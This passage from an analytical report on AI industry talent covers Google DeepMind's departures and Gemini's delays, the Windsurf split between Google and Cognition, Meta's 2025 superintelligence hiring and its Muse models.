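| Google DeepMind | about 12 | second quarter of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 |

Young companies naturally have high ratios, because they are hiring fast and few of their staff have been there long enough to want to leave. A ratio can fall because hiring slows, even if no more people quit than before. This may be how Zeki's figures fit with Google's own. Google told Axios, in *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), that it had lost a smaller share of its AI staff in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted.

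Zeki also found that 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind specialized in language models and multimodal systems (those that handle images and sound as well as text), compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan calls this a net loss, but DeepMind probably still gained specialists overall. If two people arrived for every one who left, 100 departures would have included about 19 such specialists, and the 200 arrivals about 31. The newcomers may have had less experience, however.

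The loss was heavier in the AlphaFold group, where 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left. DeepMind had moved most of the authors to other work in the preceding year, including Gemini. Several employees told Nolan they missed the open-ended science that had drawn them to DeepMind. The company had also made it harder to publish research.

Zeki leaves out managers and executives, so its figures contain little information about people like Dean. But they suggest that DeepMind could replace ordinary researchers while its best-known ones were leaving.

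### Whether the exits caused the delays

Google's models fell behind at about the same time.

| 2026 | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| February | – | Gemini 3.1 Pro leads the Artificial Analysis index |
| April | Google has a special team working on coding | – |
| May | – | Google announces Gemini 3.5 Pro for June |
| June | Shazeer goes to OpenAI; Jumper, Adler and Pritzel go to Anthropic | Gemini 3.5 Pro fails to appear |
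| August | Hassabis steps back; Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le leave | Gemini 3.5 Pro has now missed three release dates |
| September 2 | – | Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small model; it ranks tenth |
| September 30 | – | Gemini 4 Argon ties with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |

The June departures came too late to be the original cause. A model due in June should be nearly finished by May, and Shazeer, Jumper, Adler and Pritzel were all still at Google then. Google had shown signs of trouble before they left. Kahn observed in June that its best models often ranked outside the top five, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and some Chinese developers. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a report that Google discarded several candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro because they improved too little on Flash, its range of small, cheap models.

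DeepMind's own engineers mostly blamed the company's priorities, and three told Nolan that it had neglected coding. An employee who worked on training told Axios that Google had been busy defending its search engine against ChatGPT and had not prioritized agentic coding, in which a model carries out long programming tasks by itself. Anthropic, meanwhile, had specialized in it. Google had tried to buy its way into the field with the Windsurf deal in July 2025, but by the following April it still needed a special coding team, in which co-founder Sergey Brin and Kavukcuoglu took part directly.

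Compute was another difficulty, even for a company planning to spend about $205 billion in 2026. Small models take less computing power to modify, so several teams could test changes to Flash at once, while each change to a Pro model used far more. Google had enough chips in total but had decided to use many of them for something other than Gemini. Kan and colleagues argue that Google made the problem worse by selling so many chips to its competitors. They estimate that more than a fifth of the TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic. Tech Brew cites a report that Google's researchers resented such sales for limiting their own projects.

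Departures may still have contributed, but the argument for this depends on people who left before June. Kan and colleagues say they had warned clients months earlier about the number of people leaving DeepMind's reinforcement-learning teams. David Silver, one of the field's leading researchers, had left to found a startup. Developers rely on reinforcement learning to teach models to work as agents, Gemini's weakest area. These losses may have hurt Google more than the famous ones, although Gemini could also have been weak in that area because Google put too few people on it.

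Half a dozen current and former employees told Axios that low morale was contributing to the delays. Some blamed the low morale on a contract with the US military that Google had signed in April, and others said they were worn out by always being a step behind. Google denied that morale had affected its models. If the employees are right, the delays helped drive people away, and their departures then made the remaining work harder. Adler and Pritzel had worked on coding and pretraining, so replacing them in the middle of a project must have caused some delay.

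Most likely, Google chose the wrong priorities, then its models fell behind, and then senior people began to leave. The August changes fit this explanation less well. Hassabis had apparently been withdrawing for some time, and Google did not attribute his move to the delays, as Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) notes. Dean told a newspaper that a company outside Google would have more freedom to put science ahead of profit.

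### Gemini 4 after the departures

On August 7, two days after Dean left, Kan and colleagues wrote that Google's chances of reaching the frontier again had dropped to zero. They dismissed the possibility that new leaders would do better because they blamed a slow and timid culture rather than any one person.

Google gave selected users access to Gemini 4 Argon less than eight weeks later. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that it scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had led the index in February, scored only 30 on the same test. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks for agents, Google's score rose from 4% to 57%, while the best model scored 64%. Argon used more than twice as many output tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra, which made it the more expensive of the two at its standard price. It was still a frontier model,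 and Google made it generally available on October 13 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on November 18, came third on the index, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*. As a coding agent it scored 59, one point more than the two best Claude models. That margin is too small to call a lead, but Google had caught up in the area its engineers said it had neglected.

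Argon appeared fifteen weeks after Shazeer left and eight weeks after Dean did. Google's change of priorities is the better explanation for this recovery. According to Shao, Google had been moving researchers and computing power into coding since the beginning of the year, and the largest gains were in coding. If Google had depended on a few exceptional people to stay at the frontier, losing three of Gemini's four leaders should have set it back for longer.

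The recovery also fits the idea that much of the know-how belongs to the organization. When Shazeer left, Google still had the code, the training data, the results of past experiments and several thousand people who knew how to use them. Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for thirteen years, knew the work as well as anyone who had left.

But the people who left probably helped make Gemini 4. Hassabis praised its progress in his August 5 message, so Google had begun work on it while Dean and Vinyals were still there, and quite possibly before Shazeer resigned. Google has proved that it can finish a frontier model without them. The next generation of Gemini will be a harder test if Google designs and trains it entirely after their departure.

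## Windsurf, one company divided between two buyers

In July 2025 Google hired the founders and a small research group from the coding startup Windsurf and licensed its technology. Three days later another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had each continued independently after losing their founders, but Windsurf's remaining staff joined a fast-growing competitor. The case therefore gives some idea of what a founding team can build after leaving its company and how the company can do without it.

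### From OpenAI's bid to Cognition's purchase

Windsurf's main product was an integrated development environment (IDE), a program for writing, running and testing software, with a built-in AI agent called Cascade. The company had annualized sales of $82 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025). It relied heavily on other developers' models, especially Anthropic's.

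OpenAI first approached the maker of Cursor, a rival to Windsurf's code editor, but the company did not want to sell (Garfinkle, 2025, *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*). In early May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf instead for $3 billion. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, posted that a big announcement would come the next day, but none came.

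The wait hurt Windsurf. In early June, Anthropic cut off nearly all of its direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin*. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to buy access through other suppliers and restrict its free users.

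OpenAI's bid then failed, largely because of Microsoft. Microsoft sells a competing assistant, GitHub Copilot, and its partnership with OpenAI would have given it access to Windsurf's intellectual property. Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025) gives this as the main reason, while *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* gives it as one of several. OpenAI confirmed only that its exclusive negotiation period had expired.

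On Friday, July 11, Google announced that Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research and development staff were joining DeepMind. Google paid about $2.4 billion and took a non-exclusive license but no shares. Jeff Wang, Windsurf's head of business, became interim chief executive and spent the weekend negotiating. On Monday, July 14, Cognition signed an agreement to buy the rest of Windsurf for an undisclosed price.

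Google paid four-fifths of what OpenAI had offered but got no customers and only a small part of the staff. About 200 of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees went to Cognition, so Google can't have hired many more than 50. An unsourced post on Pavilion's website puts the number at 40. Even if Google hired 50, it paid about $48 million for each, compared with a little over $9 million in the Inflection deal. Google may have valued the group that highly, or paid partly to keep them away from OpenAI.

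### Who got paid

Windsurf's investors did well. Cai, Hu and Lamba report in *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* that they had put in $243 million and had last valued the company at $1.25 billion. The license fee gave them cash, and they kept their shares. Founders Fund had also invested in Cognition, according to ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal*, so it had an interest in both halves of the divided company.

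How much of the $2.4 billion reached shareholders is uncertain. A source told Cai and colleagues that the full amount was license fees. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent* cites a report that the money also covered several years' pay for the people Google hired, which would have left less for shareholders.

Most employees expected little or nothing. Startup staff usually have no vested shares until they have stayed a year, a threshold called the cliff. Carta's *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* explained that many share agreements speed up vesting if someone buys the company, but Google had bought only a license. Carta's later post, *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All*, said employees with vested shares would probably be paid, but the outlook for everyone else was unclear. It also said most of the staff had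 not reached the cliff. Fast-growing startups always have many recent hires, so this kind of deal can leave out a large part of their workforce.

Long service did not guarantee a good payout either. Prem Qu Nair, Windsurf's second employee, had worked there for more than three and a half years and had a place at DeepMind as part of the deal, but he went to Cognition instead. He said he received only 1% of what his vested shares had been worth (Business Today, *I was given an offer that would explode same day*, 2025). Nair withheld the details for legal reasons, so how typical his case was is hard to know. His account suggests that Google's offer made at least some of the money conditional on joining the company.

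Cognition's terms were much better for the staff. Cognition waived the cliffs, accelerated vesting and said that every Windsurf employee would share in the proceeds. On Monday, someone who had joined eight months earlier and had no vested shares the previous Friday could therefore expect a payment. Wang told Axios that people had cried after the Google announcement and applauded for several minutes when they heard about the Cognition deal.

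Google's license deal with Character.AI had avoided such turmoil because the startup set aside part of the fee for the employees who stayed. A license-and-hire deal therefore doesn't have to leave staff with nothing. Their treatment depends on what the founders and the board negotiate. Windsurf's employees were lucky that a second buyer wanted them within three days.

*'We Don't Believe in Work-Life Balance'* (Shibu, 2025) reports that within about three weeks of the acquisition, Cognition cut 30 Windsurf employees and offered the other 200 or so a buyout. The buyout was worth nine months' salary, and those who stayed were to expect to work six days and 80 hours a week. Wang defended the offer as a fair way to make sure people wanted the job, and predicted that the vast majority would stay. Without a count of those who accepted, retention at Cognition can't be compared with retention at Google.

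### What each buyer got

Both buyers could use Windsurf's technology because Google's license was non-exclusive, but they couldn't share its employees and customers. Windsurf's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), confirmed that Cognition acquired the intellectual property, product and trademark.

| | Google | Cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Price | about $2.4 billion | undisclosed |
| People | Mohan, Chen and a small research group | about 200 others, with strong sales and marketing teams |
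| Technology | a non-exclusive license | ownership |
| Customers | none | more than 350 businesses |
| What it lacked before | a leading coding product | an editor and a large sales force |
| What followed | Antigravity, a new coding product, after four months | Windsurf's editor alongside Cognition's agent, Devin |

Google's group built Antigravity, which Google released as a free preview on November 18, 2025, 130 days after the deal. Users can run several agents at once. The agents report their plans before they start, then edit files, run commands and test the results in a browser, according to TechBriefly's *Google launches Antigravity for Gemini 3 Pro* (2025).

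Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity*, describes the group's product as a modified version of VS Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor, with some interesting new ideas. A user quoted in HackerNoon's *Gemini 3 arrives as Google pushes beyond autocomplete* noticed that one of its menu commands still mentioned Cascade, the name of Windsurf's agent. This strongly suggests that the team reused Windsurf's code. If so, the license was more than a payment to keep investors quiet, which is how some observers had interpreted Amazon's license from Adept.

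Early users of Antigravity had mixed experiences, and many complained of errors and slow responses, according to VentureBeat's *Google Antigravity introduces agent-first architecture* (2025). In October 2026, Google built Antigravity into the Gemini app for Mac computers, according to Li's *Google Antigravity is now built into Gemini app for macOS* (2026). Mohan was still leading the product at the end of November, according to Schneider's *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (2026). He had then been at Google for more than sixteen months, which was shorter than Noam Shazeer's second stay.

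Cognition needed Windsurf's editor and sales staff. It had become famous in March 2024 with Devin, an agent that takes on whole programming tasks by itself, but Devin disappointed many early customers. Outside testers gave it 20 real engineering tasks and it completed three, according to Huxiu's *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026). Windsurf's editor suited engineers who wanted to stay in control, and its sales staff filled a gap at Cognition, which was made up mostly of engineers. Wang told Axios that the two companies' products and teams didn't really overlap.

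Huxiu reports that the purchase more than doubled Cognition's annual recurring revenue, so Cognition's own must have been less than Windsurf's $82 million. It also reports that the combined revenue from business customers grew by more than 30% in the next seven weeks. By December 2026 the combined company had annualized revenue of more than $1.4 billion, and investors valued it at $78 billion, up from $4 billion when it bought Windsurf.

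Windsurf probably contributed most at the beginning. Cognition (2026) attributes the recent growth to Devin and doesn't mention Windsurf in its December announcement. Coding models had also improved greatly since 2025, which helped every company that built products on them. But losing Windsurf's founders and research team did not destroy the business Cognition bought.

### Why a product is faster than a model

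The Antigravity team built an editor and a system for directing agents, while other people at Google trained Gemini 3 Pro, the model the product was designed for. Users could also select Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 or an open-weight model from OpenAI. The team could therefore release a competitive product without planning a pretraining run or securing a cluster to train on. For that reason, the four months it took to release Antigravity don't show how long a team takes to reach the frontier.

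Wang saw this as an advantage for Windsurf too. He told Axios that the research effort that moved to Google had required very expensive staff and computing. A company that doesn't train models can switch to whichever is best or cheapest, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly depend on their own. The disadvantage of relying on other companies' models had become obvious in June, when Anthropic withdrew Claude. A model developer can also raise prices or launch a competing product.

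The quality of the underlying model can matter more than anything the product team does. *Tech Things* points out that Cursor took off only when Claude suddenly became good at programming. Antigravity came out on the same day as Gemini 3 Pro, so its team had an excellent model to work with. The same team would have had a much harder time impressing anyone a year earlier.

Google had also hoped the Windsurf team would help improve Gemini itself. Cai and colleagues reported that the team would work on agentic coding, primarily for Gemini. Progress on the model was much slower, and Gemini did not catch up in coding until the fall of 2026, more than fourteen months after the deal. The Windsurf recruits may have helped, but many other people and a great deal of computing power also contributed.

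A small group that already knows how to build a product, and brings a license to its old code, can quickly build a new version inside a large company. Amazon's recruits from Adept had done something similar with Nova Act in nine months. Neither result shows that such a group can improve its new employer's base models nearly as quickly.

### What the deal did to startups

The first effect was on trust. Employees accept lower salaries at startups because they expect their shares to pay off if the company does well. After Windsurf, they had to consider that their founders might leave in a deal that did not count as a sale. *The AI Application Land Grab*, whose authors run a startup, predicted that people would become more wary of joining growth-stage companies, which are large enough to attract a buyer but whose newest employees have few vested shares. The authors worried less about very young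 startups.

People disagreed about how much the founders owed their staff. In Pavilion's account, Asad Zaman accused Mohan of deserting the team. Sam Jacobs thought someone making a fortune could afford to look after other people, but questioned whether anyone should expect them to. Public criticism may discourage founders from repeating the original terms, since they will want to recruit again.

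Contracts offer more reliable protection. Carta's explanation points to a remedy: vesting could speed up when a buyer licenses the technology and hires the founders, as well as when it buys the company. This is a proposal, like the contract terms that Kwok and Hutchinson discussed, and does not show that startups have rewritten their agreements. Employees have less bargaining power than investors, so they may be the last to get such a clause.

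Critics also say that license-and-hire deals hurt competition by letting large companies remove the people who might have built a serious rival and leave a weak company behind. AIwire's *Cognition AI’s Windsurf Buy Is Part of a Bigger Shift* describes startups being dismantled piece by piece without anyone announcing an acquisition. Windsurf's case supports part of this argument. The company lost its research team to Google, stopped being independent within days, and became much less likely to train a frontier model.

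Windsurf's product kept competing with Google's, under an owner that grew very quickly. The result also compares well with OpenAI's planned purchase, which would have given the whole company to a leading model developer. Ordinary acquisitions can remove independent competitors just as effectively as split deals like this one. For example, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*).

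Windsurf was not a typical case, though. It had growing sales, hundreds of business customers and a product that worked with other companies' models, all of which Cognition could use without the founders. A startup whose main asset is its ability to train new models has much less to sell once its researchers leave. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were closer to that position, and none of them returned to developing frontier models. These deals are therefore likely to harm competition more in model development than in products built on models.

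## How Meta recruited its superintelligence team in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta bought almost half of one startup to hire its chief executive, failed to buy several others, and made very large offers to researchers at rival companies. It already planned to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion that year on data centers for AI, up from $28 billion of capital spending in 2023. Because Meta had so many chips, its case is a fairly good test of whether hiring researchers is enough to catch up.

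### The trouble with Llama

When Meta released the disappointing Llama 4 in April 2025, critics accused the company of publishing benchmark figures that made the models look more competitive than they were, according to Fortune (2025). Meta repeatedly delayed Behemoth, the largest model in the family, and had no reasoning model, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba each had one. Reuters' *Zuckerberg Poached Long List of Top AI Talent for Meta* (2025) adds that several senior people had left before the hiring began.

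Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took over the recruiting. He went through research papers and listed the most-cited authors, according to eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, and then interviewed candidates himself. He met some people at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe. One researcher thought his message was a hoax and didn't answer for several days. Citations are a rough guide to who can train a model, because much of the work is unpublished engineering.

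### Half of Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta bought a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired its co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as part of the deal. Zuckerberg had reportedly been willing to invest $5 billion, while Wang had asked for $20 billion.

Meta's price for 49% of Scale valued the company at about $29 billion, twice investors' valuation thirteen months earlier. At the old valuation, the stake would have cost about $7 billion. Meta paid the other $7 billion or so for Scale's growth since then and for Wang and the colleagues who came with him, but outsiders can't tell how much was for each.

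In a memo to staff that Fortune published in full, Zuckerberg called Wang the most impressive founder of his generation and pointed out that Scale had worked on almost all the leading models. Wang had not made his name by training frontier models, but he must have learned a good deal from Scale's work about the kinds of data Meta's competitors were buying. Few researchers at any one of those companies could have told Meta as much about the others.

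Meta kept its stake small and nonvoting to avoid scrutiny from the Federal Trade Commission, which was awaiting a ruling in its antitrust case against the company. ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence Labs, Continues AI Recruitment* describes a second 49% purchase, apparently of a venture capital fund run by Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, as another way to recruit people without taking control of a business.

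Scale lost some of its most important customers because of the deal. A developer that orders training data reveals what it wants its next model to do well, and Meta's competitors did not want to reveal that to a supplier Meta half owned. Within days of the announcement, Google was reportedly planning to stop using Scale, and OpenAI said it was winding down its work with the company. In July 2025 Scale cut jobs, citing overhiring and changes in the market, and said it was not profitable. The lost orders probably added to its problems, but it might have had to cut jobs anyway if it had hired too many people.

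Scale remained independent under Jason Droege, previously its head of strategy, and then under Francis deSouza, whom it appointed in July 2026. Scale had never developed frontier models, so Meta did not remove a potential competitor, whereas Microsoft arguably had with Inflection. But other developers lost a neutral supplier that many of them had used.

### From failed purchases to eleven hires

Meta also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Investors had valued it at $30 billion when it had about 20 employees. Sutskever refused to sell. Meta then hired Gross, another co-founder, who was running the company.

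Zuckerberg also discussed buying Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had founded the previous year. Those talks, and others with the search startup Perplexity, ended in disagreements over price and strategy. Meta later hired Andrew Tulloch, one of Thinking Machines' co-founders. It was the second time Meta had hired a founder after failing to buy the company, and neither hire brought in the company's other researchers.

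On June 30, 2025, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division that combined the teams working on Llama, AI products and long-term research with a new group to build the next generation of models. That group became TBD Lab. Wang would lead the division as chief AI officer. Friedman, who had run the software site GitHub, would lead its work on products and applied research.

The memo named eleven other recruits. In *Zuck's Eleven*, Siegler counted seven from OpenAI, two from Google, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a voice-assistant startup. Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* that Meta had signed four of the seven OpenAI recruits on Friday, June 27: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren.

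Meta had plenty of people who had pretrained Llama models but hardly anyone who had built a competitive reasoning model, and Zuckerberg's descriptions of the recruits show that Meta was trying to fill this gap. Eight of the eleven had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI or Google, including Trapit Bansal, whom he credited with pioneering reinforcement learning on chains of thought (the written steps such a model produces before its answer). The other three had specialized in image generation, voice, and running models efficiently. He mentioned pretraining for only one person, Jack Rae, who had been a technical lead for Gemini.

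At least four of the recruits had worked on the same OpenAI model, o4-mini. Although Meta made its offers individually, some members of the new team therefore already knew how to work together. They no longer had the code and data they had used at OpenAI.

Zuckerberg wrote that he wanted a "small talent-dense effort" that would reach the frontier "in the next year or so". In July, Meta also hired Ruoming Pang, who had led the team building Apple's foundation models, and several of his engineers told colleagues they planned to leave for Meta or elsewhere, according to Fortune (2025). Meta offered many millions of dollars a year, far more than Apple paid for similar work.

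### How the offers worked

Offers of this size usually combine a salary, a signing bonus, performance bonuses and shares that vest over several years. The press tends to report the total, which depends on the share price and on whether the person stays.

Suppose a four-year offer consists of $2 million a year in salary, a $10 million signing bonus and $80 million in shares that vest evenly over the period. It is worth $98 million if the share price stays the same and $178 million if the price doubles immediately. Someone who leaves after a year at the original price receives $32 million, or less if the contract requires them to repay the bonus. A newspaper could therefore accurately report the offer as worth $98 million or $178 million even if the recruit truthfully denies having received that much.

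Some of the famous figures from 2025 are much better established than others.

| Figure | What it was said to be | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| $14.3 billion | The price of 49% of Scale AI | Meta announced it |
| $100 million | Signing bonuses offered to OpenAI staff | Meta said a few leaders would get total pay of that size |
| $250 million | Four years' pay for Matt Deitke | He reportedly accepted; the breakdown is not public |
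| $1.5 billion | Up to six years' pay for Andrew Tulloch | Meta rejected the figure; he turned down the offer |

OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in annual pay. Meta replied that only a small number of leadership jobs came with $100 million, and that the figure covered the whole pay package, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). Altman had a reason to make his competitor look desperate, while Meta had a reason to play down the figure in front of its existing staff. Other reports put the packages offered to people at OpenAI and Google at between $1 million and $100 million. These accounts suggest that $100 million was near the top of the range for total pay, and that most recruits got much less.

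Deitke's reported offer was well above that range. He was 24 and had co-founded Vercept, an AI-agent startup with about ten employees. He turned down $125 million, met Zuckerberg, and accepted $250 million, about fifteen times the $16.5 million Vercept had raised.

The figure for Tulloch is the least reliable measure of what Meta paid. The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* reports that the offer was supposedly worth up to $1.5 billion over six years and that Meta had called this "ridiculous". The total assumed the highest possible bonuses and a strong share price, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Tulloch refused the offer but joined a few months later, in October 2025, for an amount that neither side disclosed.

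### Why people said no

Some of the researchers Zuckerberg approached doubted the quality of Meta's AI work, and others were unsure where they would fit as the company reorganized. They also saw a conflict between his plans and the views of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. Startup founders had another reason to refuse, because they owned shares that might become worth more than any salary and could lose much of that value by leaving.

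In response to Meta's recruiting, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told employees that the company was adjusting their pay. Altman argued that people who believed in their company's mission would beat people who had come for the money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company would not match individual offers because paying one person many times more than an equally skilled colleague would be unfair.

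Amodei was defending a policy that also saved Anthropic money. Still, Meta had to consider how its existing employees would feel about working beside newcomers who earned far more. At least eight people left Meta Superintelligence Labs within two months of its launch, according to a Business Insider report summarized by TipRanks. Most were veterans who had helped build Meta's AI infrastructure. Meta said some departures were normal in an organization of that size. The division had about 3,000 employees, so eight departures in two months is a low rate, equivalent to less than 2% a year. Reporters may well have missed some, though, and losing a few veterans who know how the systems work can matter more than their number suggests.

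### Who stayed

Most of the recruits stayed through the first summer. Field's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* found that only one active member of TBD Lab, Ethan Knight, had left by the end of August 2025, after a few weeks there. A Meta spokesperson said that two other researchers who left, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, belonged to the wider division. That distinction matters for measuring retention because TBD Lab was the group Zuckerberg had built to reach the frontier, though The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) dismissed it as hair-splitting. Zhao reportedly threatened to return to OpenAI soon after he arrived, but stayed and became the division's chief scientist.

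Meta kept reorganizing its AI division. In August 2025 Wang split it into four parts, covering large models, long-term research, products and infrastructure. He dissolved a group named AGI Foundations but laid nobody off, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*. Meta also paused AI hiring that month. In October it cut 600 jobs, about a fifth of the division, but spared TBD Lab and recruited Tulloch. LeCun, who had founded Meta's long-term AI research and shaped it over twelve years, left in November to start his own company.

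The later departures of well-known recruits give some indication of whether Meta could keep the people it wanted, but the job cuts do not.

| Recruit | Joined | Left | Time at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Knight | Summer 2025 | August 2025 | A few weeks |
| Ruoming Pang | July 2025 | Early 2026 | About 7 months |
| Jiahui Yu | June 2025 | August 2026 | Nearly 14 months |
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | September 2026 | 11 months |

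Yu was one of the eleven people in Zuckerberg's memo. He had helped set up TBD Lab and led its work on models that handle images and video as well as text. 智东西 reports that he left to start a company, saying he had come to see a neglected problem, which he did not name, as vital to humanity's future.

At most ten of the eleven were therefore still at Meta in late 2026, and possibly fewer, because researchers can leave without an announcement and Meta does not publish a list of who remains. Wang still ran the division that November, seventeen months after he arrived.

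Tulloch's exit got more attention because of the money. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he put off leaving until the company launched its Muse assistant and a new family of open models, which it did the day before the news came out. According to The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was going to Anthropic, but neither company had confirmed this. If he had accepted the reported $1.5 billion, paid evenly over six years, he would have earned about $230 million for eleven months' work. Paying in installments limits a company's losses when someone leaves early, but evidently it doesn't guarantee that they will stay.

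Tulloch had already worked at Meta for eleven years before he left for OpenAI in 2023 and later co-founded Thinking Machines. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz, another co-founder of the startup, returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and joined Meta in August. Meta was gaining and losing people from the same small group, so each hire gave it a year or two of a researcher's work and only a temporary advantage over competitors.

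Hiring a team together did not guarantee that it would stay, either. In June 2026 Meta hired the co-founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a safety startup that had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. The group came to make Meta's products safer, not to train its models, and stayed for about three months. Meta had parted with them by early October (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). A spokesperson blamed a clash of working styles (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*).

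## What Meta's new team produced, from Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first language model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, 282 days after Mark Zuckerberg announced the division on June 30, 2025. Meta released version 1.1 in July, which some accounts mistakenly give as the original release date. On October 12, 469 days after the announcement, Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which scored within two points of the best model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Zuckerberg had hoped to reach the frontier in a year or so, and it took a little over fifteen months. By mid-November, Meta's models were well behind again.

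### Muse Spark and its updates

Muse Spark is a reasoning model that accepts text, images and speech. Unlike the Llama models, it is not open-weight. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 52 points at launch, behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier, but it was not a reasoning model, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

The new model was weakest at long tasks. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work with chess-style ratings, it scored 1,427 against GPT-5.4's 1,676, according to The Decoder. If the ratings work as they do in chess, graders would prefer GPT-5.4's work about four times in five. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) acknowledges that the model still had gaps in coding and long agentic tasks.

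From July, Meta updated the model about once a month. *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 Multimodal Reasoning Evaluation Guide* (Laurent, 2026) dates version 1.1 to July 9. The scores in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1*, *Muse Spark 1.2* and *Muse Spark 1.3* (all 2026), and from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

| Release in 2026 | Days since founding | Score at the time | Position |
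|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April 8 | 282 | 52 | Fourth |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July 9 | 374 | 51 | 9 points behind Claude Fable 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.2, August 5 | 401 | 54 | 7 points behind Claude Opus 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, September 2 | 429 | 61 | 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Muse Wonder Full, October 12 | 469 | 56 | 2 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 |

Scores from different months aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis keeps making its index harder. The original Muse Spark had 52 points in April but 43 by July. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that had become too easy and gave more weight to private questions, which developers can't train their models to answer. Meta's gap to the leader is a better guide, and it shrank from nine points to two in three months.

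Artificial Analysis announced on day 429 that Meta had reached the frontier with version 1.3. Alexandr Wang said the same day that the model was competitive with Fable 5.1 and better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). The version on general release tied with Sol at 61 on the index, and a stronger setting available only to Meta's partners scored 62. Fable 5.1 was still five points ahead of the public version, a larger margin than Meta's gain since August. Day 469 is therefore the safer figure for Meta's time to frontier.

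In September, between those two releases, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that works on its own virtual computer. Zuckerberg wanted it to pursue a person's goals around the clock, he explained in Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*. Muse topped the US download charts in less than two weeks and had more than 2.5 million downloads by September 22, according to Wallstreetcn's *扎克伯格谈Muse*.

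Fewer than 200 people built the assistant, according to Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). They built a prototype within two weeks in February, then spent seven months making it reliable, testing it against a list of more than a hundred abilities. Like the Windsurf group at Google, they could build a product while other people worked on the models.

### How good Muse Wonder was

Wonder Full scored 56 on the index at its release. By Chen's account, that tied it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and put it above GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Vals, another testing company, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks and near the top on several other tests. Only subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's coding tool, could use Wonder Full, but other developers could buy access to the weaker Muse Wonder.

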